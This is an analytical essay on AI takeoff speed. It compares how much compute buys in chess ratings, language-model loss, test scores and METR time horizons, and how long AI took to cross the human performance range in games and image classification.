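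The argument so far leaves out how much compute the extra reliability requires. If, purely for illustration, the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, cutting errors tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, takes 100 times the compute, or about 6.6 doublings. That is 13 years on a 24-month doubling trend, five years on a nine-month trend and a little under three years at fivefold annual growth. The result depends heavily on the exponent. The same gain would take only 10 times the compute if errors were inversely proportional to compute itself, and 10,000 times if they were inversely proportional to its fourth root.

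The chain example gives only limited support for a fast takeoff, because longer chains make success rise more steeply against per-step reliability but not against compute. On a chain of n steps with a per-step error rate of ε, success is approximately e^(−nε). It equals 10% when nε is 2.3 and 90% when nε is 0.105, so errors must fall by a factor of about 22 in between, whether the chain has 200 steps or 20,000. Under the square-root assumption, this takes about 480 times the compute, or 8.9 doublings, for any long chain. On a longer chain, the rise from 10% to 90% starts later but takes just as many doublings. The example does explain why a slowdown on tests of short tasks is poor evidence of a slowdown on long ones. For success on long tasks to rise quickly, errors must still fall quickly as compute grows.

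The assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step is also only roughly right. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a version of it for METR's time-horizon tasks, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person one day would complete a quarter of those that take two days. Its 99% time horizon is only about a seventieth of its 50% time horizon.

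Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepted Gus Hamilton's finding that agents become less likely to fail per minute the further they get into a task. Hamilton replaces the task length t in the decay formula with t^k (a different k from the steepness above) and estimates k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work about 35% of the time, but its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher, so Ord regards horizons at that level of reliability as deeply uncertain. This is a serious gap in knowledge because much useful work requires 99% reliability.

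Reducing the chance of failure lengthens horizons more when the failure rate declines over the course of a task. In Hamilton's model, cutting the chance of failure tenfold at every point in a task lengthens every horizon by a factor of 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, compared with 10 in the simple chain. If the chance of failure were inversely proportional to the square root of compute, the same hundredfold increase in compute would make horizons about 46 times longer.

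Sinha and colleagues found the opposite pattern in some models, whose accuracy fell as the task went on. When the team planted wrong answers early in a conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. The two findings need not conflict, because the addition task repeats the same step, while METR's tasks vary. Ord had pointed out that mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the average failure rate appear to fall, because the agent fails the harder ones early.

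An agent that can catch its own mistakes may also become more reliable without a training run a hundred times larger. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it does as well as an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps. The checking and repair use extra compute each time the agent works.

### Steep in which unit?

In the chain example, a hundredfold increase in compute raised one measure by 0.9 percentage points, another by almost 70 points and a third by a factor of ten. All three describe the same improvement, so whether progress was slight or dramatic depends on which one is used to measure capability.

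Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem has no solution at present, because AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 50 to 60. Test scores lack this property. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

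Lewis contends that two popular charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The first shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, it has risen in a straight line of about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second shows METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially. On METR's tasks, the time horizon doubles with each additional six percentage points or so of tasks solved. Lewis suggests that this is because the time people need for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, part of the exponential growth in time horizons comes from measuring difficulty in human hours.

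The straight line is no more fundamental, because the index relies on an assumed formula for converting test scores into capability. Lewis notes that other formulas fit the results about as well, and each would space the models differently. Test designers also keep writing new tests for whatever models are current, which can further change the trend's shape.

Taking either scale literally leads to odd conclusions. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Saying that each doubling outweighs everything before it is reasonable for chips, because a chip made this year counts for as much as an identical one made last year. It is far from clear that each added minute of time horizon also counts for as much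 as the one before.

Lewis considers the reply that hours are the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour. He thinks this has some force, but that the link between time horizons and economic value is too loose to settle the matter. He also points out that the reply is awkward for people who expect rapid change. If capability is exponential in test scores, the gap between a five-year-old and a mathematician also spans many orders of magnitude, and an AI system could be a hundred times better than an average expert and still be far below the best.

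His argument undermines both the claim that progress is slowing because each new model adds fewer points and the claim that progress is explosive because the curve bends upwards. Both depend on the choice of unit. Even the difference between logarithmic and power-law returns partly depends on it. If a measure of capability follows a power law in compute, its logarithm shows logarithmic returns, and without an interval scale there is no fact about which of the two is the true measure.

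Relabelling the capability axis does not change the date of any system, as long as better systems stay above worse ones. If AI first matched an average professional at some task in one year and the best professional three years later, the crossing took three years, whether the chart in between looked straight, curved or flat. The number of doublings in FLOP is also unchanged, because FLOP can be counted and have a true zero. Lewis's objection therefore does not apply to the formula D × T, which contains no unit of capability. The objection does rule out inferring a fast or slow takeoff from the bend in a capability chart.

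The choice of milestones can considerably change how long a takeoff appears to last. Lewis accepts that forecasters may extend a trend to a fixed threshold, but he warns that the whole argument about what will happen in the world then depends on that threshold. Davidson calls his own starting point of 20% of tasks fairly arbitrary. He thought that a single success such as automated driving could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and that at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. On an S-curve with steepness k, going from 1% to 99% success takes 9.2/k doublings, more than twice as many as going from 10% to 90%. With the steepness that Khatri and colleagues measured and fivefold growth in compute, going from 10% to 90% takes 16 months, while going from 1% to 99% takes nearly three years.

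## How steep the measured returns to compute are

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten made probably the strongest case that returns to compute are shallow, in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades, improving roughly ten billion times in total. This growth was important, but society felt it gradually and the basic nature of human life stayed the same. People value computing for what they can do with it, and Felten thought that attempts to turn it into things like better health met sharply diminishing returns.

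Felten's example from AI was chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, even though both hardware and chess algorithms improved exponentially. He found it plausible that designing better machines would show the same diminishing returns, which would rule out an explosion of self-improving AI.

A ten-billion-fold increase is about 33 doublings. Anyone who expects the next ten doublings to have an effect that the last 33 didn't must explain why they would be different. Chess is a good place to look for an explanation, because records of both skill and computing power go back to the 1950s.

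### Sixty years of computer chess

Chess organisations measure skill with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64% of the points in a match, counting a draw as half a point. Beginners are rated about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 points per doubling. Deep Blue's team, whose IBM machine beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts the gain at 30 to 60 points per doubling.

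The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is 2,082 rating points. At 73 points per doubling of compute, closing it takes nearly 29 doublings, a factor of about 400 million. The computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, or one doubling every 2.2 years, so D × T gives a crossing time of about 61 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the actual crossing at about 49 years, from a 1957 program rated around 800 to Rybka 1.2, which passed the best human rating in 2006. AI Impacts found no transparent source for the early ratings, so the starting point is uncertain. Still, shallow returns and slow growth in compute are more than enough to explain why the crossing took decades.

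The 73 points probably include some of the programmers' work. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had improved by around 50 points a year for four decades, and that noisy estimates were consistent with hardware supplying about half of the improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a more direct test, using versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, so better algorithms contributed the equivalent of five doublings of computing power. Hardware contributed about three doublings over the same eight years, as a good home processor became about eight times faster at running the program.

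By contrast, Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. In their data, computing power and algorithms improved together for six decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone also includes gains from algorithms. They defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments in these fields, which show that more compute helps but not that it accounts for the whole slope. If hardware supplied only half of Grace's 50 points a year, hardware alone would have taken more than 80 years to cross the human range.

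The returns also depend on how much compute a program already uses. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports matches between two copies of Stockfish 8, one with half the other's thinking time, repeated down through twelve halvings. With the least time, the program examined about 4,300 positions per move and had a rating of 1903. Five doublings raised its rating to 2977, higher than any person's. The last of the twelve doublings added only 14 points.

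Once a good program existed, 32 times the compute raised it from the level of a decent amateur to beyond the world champion. At 73 points per doubling, the same gain would have taken almost 15 doublings instead of five. With compute growing fivefold a year, five doublings take a little over two years. But matches between versions of one program exaggerate rating gaps. The two versions of Stockfish were 631 points apart in the developers' own matches and 379 apart on a list that includes many rival programs. If the gap here shrank by the same proportion, the five doublings would add about 650 points instead of 1,074, which is still well above the historical average.

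The flattening at the top occurs because nobody can play better than perfectly, as Felten explains in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). By his rough reckoning, a program that makes a mistake on 1% of its moves plays half of its fifty-move games without error. It therefore scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts its rating at most about 200 points below perfection. He cited an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play, when the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500. Small gains near that ceiling reflect the limits of chess and are poor evidence about work that leaves more room for improvement.

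Chess algorithms may also be a poor guide to how other kinds of intelligence respond to scale. Grace used the correlation between people's brain size and intelligence to estimate, very roughly, a gain of around 300 rating points per doubling of brain size. People's brains vary in size by only about 10%, so this correlation is a weak basis for extrapolating to a full doubling, and she treats the result as no more than suggestive.

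### What a straight line on a rating chart means

Readers objected that a linear rise in Elo rating is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten agreed that the choice of scale is partly a matter of convention. Exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale that makes the same predictions, and chess programs' progress looks exponential on it. He preferred the ordinary scale because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate, and because the US federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

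Ratings are a reasonable way to sort players, but the order alone doesn't show how much difference a rating gap makes. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against any fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year and doubles them every 2.4 years. Each doubling of compute adds 73 points, which means that the rating rises with the logarithm of compute while the odds rise as a power of compute, with an exponent of roughly 0.6.

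Changing the scale does not change how long chess programs took to improve, though. To go from scoring 10% against a given champion to scoring 90%, a program has to gain about 760 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. Felten was right that progress in chess was slow on any scale, but his argument is wrong if it treats the straight line as the cause of the slow progress.

Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go, almost exactly the same as in chess. But the compute behind Go programs doubled about every year, twice as fast as in chess, and their ratings rose by 84 points a year, compared with 38 in chess. The comparison is loose, because computing power explained only 49% of the variation in Go and good data on computing power there start in 1990. It still fits the prediction from D × T that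 equally shallow returns produce faster progress when compute grows faster. If the compute behind chess programs had grown fivefold a year, the 29 doublings from beginner to champion would have taken about 12 years.

Logarithmic returns to compute also appear outside games. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the error of a three-day temperature forecast by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In oil exploration, a tenfold increase was associated with a 43-percentage-point gain in BP's success rate at offshore exploratory wells, after adjusting for the depletion of easy sites. A gain that size would transform an oil company's finances, while the forecasting improvement sounds trivial, even though both relationships are logarithmic.

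In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten models how steady improvement can have an abrupt effect. He imagines a task, such as image recognition, where the AI's error rate falls exponentially and the human error rate stays fixed. The AI adds no value until it becomes more accurate than people, after which the value it adds to each decision starts to climb. If the AI's error rate halves every year, half of the possible gain comes in the first year after it overtakes people and seven-eighths within three years, so the curve looks like a step when plotted over a long period.

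Felten did not think this was anywhere near an intelligence explosion, because the step on each task is limited to the errors that people were making. That seems right for a single task, but the model weakens the inference from his first example. On any task where machines were still worse than people, many doublings of computing power could pass with no visible effect.

### Prediction error in language models

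A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that loss fell along a smooth power law as they added compute, data or parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Several leading developers concluded from these *scaling laws* that larger training runs would reliably produce better models.

Ord drew almost the opposite lesson in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). The exponent for compute was only 0.05, so halving the loss took about 20 doublings of compute, a factor of a million. If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires rises as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that the power is rarely above 3 in practice. He describes the laws as proof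 of poor but predictable scaling. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already achieved one halving, that the next would take another factor of a million, and that the one after that would probably be out of reach.

His arithmetic is correct, but loss has the same units problem as chess ratings. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment. A model with a loss of 6 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 400 equally likely options, while a loss of 3 corresponds to about 20 options. Loss also has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict every word of ordinary text, so no amount of compute could keep halving it.

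Ord points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Under the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only about 19%, yet each model was perceptibly better than the last. Ord thinks that needing 70 times the resources for a perceptible improvement would normally be a bad sign. But he grants that progress over time has been impressive, and that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures.

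Ord cites estimates that compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of a million in about five and a half years. If compute doubled every 24 months and algorithms didn't improve, the same increase would take about 40 years.

DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Its curve of loss against compute bends slightly on logarithmic axes, which Ord reads as even worse returns than a power law. He also thinks better algorithms only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, without changing the curve's steepness. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It suggests that most algorithmic progress between 2017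 and 2023 could come from the switch to transformers from an older kind of network and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and training text. Both changes reduce the compute needed by a larger factor at larger scales, which makes the curve steeper as well as shifting it, although part of the evidence is extrapolation.

If this is right, some of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress depended on larger budgets, and the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, addresses this problem by estimating both how much capability rises over time at a fixed training budget and how much the compute needed for a fixed capability falls.

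*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80% to 90% of the differences in frontier performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Compute's large share at the frontier does not show that returns to compute are steep. Frontier compute in that dataset grew about 5,000-fold, and an input that grows that much can account for nearly all the differences even if each doubling adds little.

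### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities change sharply. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected tasks on which performance stayed near chance across a wide range of scales and then rose quickly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump, because many of these tasks gave no credit for an answer that was almost right. When Schaeffer's team scored arithmetic by how close each answer came, the improvement looked smooth.

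A ten-digit answer is correct only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole number right 11% of the time, and at 95% per digit it gets the whole number right 60% of the time. Steady improvement per digit therefore appears as a leap on a chart of whole answers.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a similar flat start. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* covers GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than chance, and some did worse because they could not handle the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

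The critics seem to be right that many apparent jumps come from the measure, so these jumps are weak evidence for a discontinuity in the underlying model. But a model can still go from useless to useful within a few doublings of compute, even if nothing inside it jumped. A bank that needs a correct ten-digit total can't use one with only eight correct digits, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for the bank. GPQA Diamond is not an example of such a fast change, because scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and a 60-point rise therefore takes 100,000 times as much compute.

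### Longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues also used their word-and-number addition task to test whether larger models can keep going for longer. The task supplies all the knowledge and instructions a model needs. They gave two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, one word per turn and asked for the running total, without letting them work it out in writing. The models ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

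All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a single-step test would have shown little difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models stayed accurate for much longer. The gains did not appear to shrink with size, although the team declined to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four models. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Taking a vote over repeated attempts did not reproduce the benefit of size.

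The experiment supports the claim that scale improves reliability even when a task needs no extra knowledge. It varies model size rather than compute, so it measures returns to compute only indirectly. Its task, keeping a running sum, is also far simpler than a real project, and Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a slope for time horizons using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each family contains models of several sizes built with much the same algorithms, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on standard tests. They then fitted one shared slope to 30 data points covering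 about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The time horizon grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454. Ten times the compute made the horizon 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute. A straight line on logarithmic axes accounted for 91% of the variation within each group, and for 95% after the team corrected for the larger models being trained on too little text for their size.

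This is the most direct measurement of the returns that matter for long tasks, but it covers only two model families, both from 2024, before most developers began training models to reason at length. The points also level off somewhat at the top, and a more flexible curve, with returns that decline as compute grows, fits a little better. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

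Their slope also leaves out the compute developers spend on experiments to improve algorithms. At OpenAI, total research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Taken at face value, this implies an exponent close to one, about twice the figure for training compute alone. But the two could have risen together for other reasons, such as a growing research staff, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison within one family of models.

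The Epoch Capabilities Index gives only a rough upper limit on the comparable slope, because its trend reflects compute and everything else that changed. If training compute grew fivefold a year and accounted for all of the index's recent rise of 14 points a year, ten times the compute would add 20 points. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, are about 10 points apart on the index.

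### Compute spent while answering

A developer pays for a training run once and every later use of the model benefits, whereas compute spent while answering must be bought again for each question. The chess results mostly measure this second kind of compute, because a traditional chess program has no large training run and uses extra compute to examine more positions before each move. Felten's main example is therefore a better guide to the returns to longer thinking than to larger training runs.

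For language models, longer thinking mostly means writing out intermediate steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. No increase in model size in their experiments helped nearly as much. However, part of the benefit is a one-time gain from letting the model work step by step, and each additional step still requires more writing.

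Once a model is reasoning, the returns look more like those in chess. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of scores on a difficult school mathematics competition. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, both for compute used in training and for compute used in answering questions. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord has warned that such charts can be highly misleading because each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used.

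The two kinds of compute also interact. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. Models also improve somewhat when answer length is fixed, but he thinks too little to drive AI progress. He expects more of the future gains to come from using more compute for each answer, and concludes that timelines are longer than many people think. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier for non-reasoning models has risen by only 6 points a year, less than half the overall pace. This is consistent with reasoning being important, but the index can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers.

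This matters for takeoff because a developer can raise the compute spent on an answer a hundredfold overnight, without waiting for new chips. It can do this for a few valuable problems, but doing it for every user would take about a hundred times the computing capacity, so the hardware trend would again be the limit. Ord has also asked whether the cost of running AI agents might be growing faster than their time horizons. If so, AI would become less cost-competitive with human labour on the longest tasks it can complete, even as those tasks got longer.

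### The same models on different scales

The table converts the main results to a common increase in compute.

| Measure | Kind of compute | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of language models (2020 scaling law) | Training | Falls by 11% |
| GPQA Diamond score, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training | Rises by 12 percentage points |
| Time horizon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Training | 2.8 times longer |
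| Chess rating, 1957–2019 | Mostly answering | Rises by 242 points |
| Odds of winning at chess, from the same ratings | Mostly answering | 4 times better |

Ten times as much compute multiplies a chess program's odds of winning by more than it multiplies a language model's time horizon, even though chess is the standard example of shallow returns and the time horizon is the usual example of explosive progress. Progress in chess looks slow because people plot the logarithm of the odds and because the compute behind it took seven years to grow tenfold.

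Test scores and time horizons can even come from the same answers. Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of their horizons from tests that included GPQA, so the same improvement can appear as a modest rise in points on one chart and a near-tripling of task length on another. The conversion is valid if harder questions correspond to much longer human tasks, which is an assumption about the tasks rather than about how models respond to compute.

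None of the measured returns to training compute in the table grows faster than compute itself. Even the time horizon grows less than proportionally, with an exponent of 0.454. At that exponent, training compute alone would double the time horizon every 11 months if compute grew fivefold a year, and every four and a half years if compute doubled every 24 months.

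## How much compute separates weak from strong human performance

With returns this gradual, AI can cross the human range quickly only if the range is narrow or compute grows very fast. The best-known argument that the range is narrow comes from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence that runs from mice through chimpanzees and humans to minds far beyond any person's, and on it the "village idiot" and Einstein almost touch. People usually picture only the part between those two, because the minds they deal with fall there.

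His reason was that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs much more. One early reader objected that a mouse has all three parts too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, thought Einstein belonged far to the right.

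The essay does not say how long AI would take to get from one level to the other, but many readers concluded that the time might be short. Scott Alexander wrote in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that, for all anyone knew, an AI that matched a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

That conclusion needs an extra step, because minds with similar designs can still be many doublings of compute apart in performance. The same version of Stockfish can play like a decent amateur or beat anyone alive, depending on how long it searches. A small change in design can also affect performance as much as many doublings of compute.

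### Brain size as a stand-in for compute

Brain size is the closest biological equivalent to compute. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', or two doublings, yet people developed language, science and technology and chimpanzees did not. According to the brain-scaling argument, AI systems might likewise improve disproportionately as their hardware grows. Two doublings take four years if compute doubles every 24 months, and about ten months if it grows fivefold a year. Brain size varies even less among people. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, which is half a doubling.

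Yudkowsky puts little weight on the fourfold figure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human family, had been enough, modern humans would probably have evolved much sooner. From the fourfold figure he concludes only that five million years of better algorithms did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, which counts against theories in which every gain in ability requires exponentially more hardware.

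He also infers that better algorithms made larger brains more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra brain tissue had brought little benefit, a more efficient design should have let the brain shrink and do the same work with less energy, but it grew fourfold. Growth may have stopped while extra tissue was still useful, because large heads make childbirth difficult.

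Comparisons between people are harder to interpret. Brain size correlates only about 0.3 with measured IQ, so it accounts for roughly 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice as much scientific work as an average person, but his brain was not twice as large. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that something other than brain size made the difference.

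Even comparisons of raw brain volume depend on the unit. Alexander notes that the largest and smallest men's brains in his sample are about as far apart as the smallest one and a chimpanzee's, which measures 275 to 500 cubic centimetres. That is roughly right in cubic centimetres, but in doublings the gap to the chimpanzee is two to four times the gap between the men.

AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans now excel at. By that standard, it is unclear whether humans are much better than their predecessors. If evolution had selected for what humans now excel at, it could presumably have produced a chimp-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets a group pool what its members learn.

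Paul Christiano had made a similar case, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the "changing selection pressures" argument. As *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, evolution optimises for fitness and raises intelligence only when that helps, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful. An AI at the chimpanzee stage should therefore already be quite valuable, and AI would become useful many doublings of compute before it matched a person.

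These replies seem right about apes, and they make the brain-scaling argument a weak basis for a forecast. AI Impacts also points out that if extra hardware brought unusually large gains at low cost, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI approached human level. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but AI could still move quickly from weak to strong human performance.

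### How long machines took to cross the range

AI's record on particular tasks is more direct evidence, and most of it suggests that the range of human performance is wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collected the first cases, and later studies dated them more carefully. In chess, AI took about 49 years to cross that range, by AI Impacts' estimate.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
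|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Level with the best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner, between about 1956 and 1961 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | Over 33 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| Limit poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

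According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the date when Go programs entered the human range rests on informed guesses, because early programs did not play in tournaments. In 1997, the leading program beat an 11-year-old, but only with a head start of 11 stones. The end date is clearer, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

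Arthur Samuel demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956, and by 1962 it had beaten a good local player. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew with cancer. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts concludes that Chinook was close to the best human level, though it never beat Tinsley. AI Impacts also warns that accounts of these events conflict.

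People who write programs to play the video game StarCraft told Korzekwa (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) that a program could probably beat a new player from the start, even without the built-in opponent's access to hidden information. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, by five games to none. How good AlphaStar was depends partly on whether a program may give commands faster than a person can. By October 2019, a new version could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

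The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks* and apply to limit Texas hold 'em, a version with fixed bet sizes. The first date is for a program that already played above average, so crossing the full human range took longer than 18 years.

Image classification is the exception. The task in the ImageNet contest is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. Five volunteers tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. Three years later, a network reached 4.5%, beating the 5.1% of the better of two trained annotators. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead measures the time AI took to go from twice the human error rate to half of it, and finds that this took four years.

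Part of the contrast between the board games and ImageNet comes from which people the machines are compared with. In the board games, the human range extends to people who have devoted their lives to the game. Nobody devotes their life to labelling ImageNet pictures, and the annotators had practised on only a few hundred. A dedicated champion might have stayed ahead of machines for longer.

AI has sometimes crossed the top of the human performance range much faster than the rest of it. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range at *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade.

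### From years to doublings

To estimate how many doublings of compute separate weak from strong human performance, divide the time AI took to cross that range by the doubling time of compute. The compute behind Go programs doubled about once a year, so a 30-year crossing used about 30 doublings, a billionfold increase. Price-performance that doubles every 24 months accounts for only 15 of those doublings, so the other 15 must have come mainly from developers spending more. On a constant budget, the same increase would have taken 60 years.

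Algorithms also improved, so the gap in effective compute was wider. If they contributed as much as compute, which Grace found roughly true of chess, the gap was 60 doublings, a factor of a billion billion, so no conceivable budget could have taken a 1987 program to the top of Go. The gains from algorithms also came unevenly. Readers of Alexander's essay noted that one version of AlphaGo had used about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips, while the version that beat Ke Jie ran on a single machine.

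The same conversion gives a much smaller gap for image classification. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the compute used in leading training runs doubles about six times in three years. Better price-performance would have accounted for only one and a half of those doublings. If algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a common estimate for language models, the gap in effective compute was about 11 doublings.

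Both inputs are general trends rather than measurements of the winning networks, and the allowance for algorithms is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Those extremes would put the ImageNet gap between 6.5 and 31 doublings.

On the central estimates, AI went from weak to strong human performance in image classification in a tenth of the time it took in Go, because image classification needed a fifth as many doublings of physical compute and its compute grew twice as fast. If training compute now grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute doubles about every three months. AI would then cross a gap like ImageNet's in just under three years and a gap like Go's in about 15 years.

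### Why people differ so much

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect large differences between people however hard it is to improve a brain. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them impair thinking, people will vary in ability. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but an engineer can't infer from this how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but that doesn't make the step from one to the other easy for an AI developer.

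Human brains are similar but differ widely in performance, and neither fact shows whether AI will cross the human range easily.

Training explains another large part of the variation. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019), Matthew Barnett separates the ability to learn from the competence that learning produces. Magnus Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his advantage over someone who never plays is weak evidence of how differently their brains work. Barnett thought that people with equal background and motivation would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. He has since softened this view and holds that learning rates are highly unequal, though less unequal than performance.

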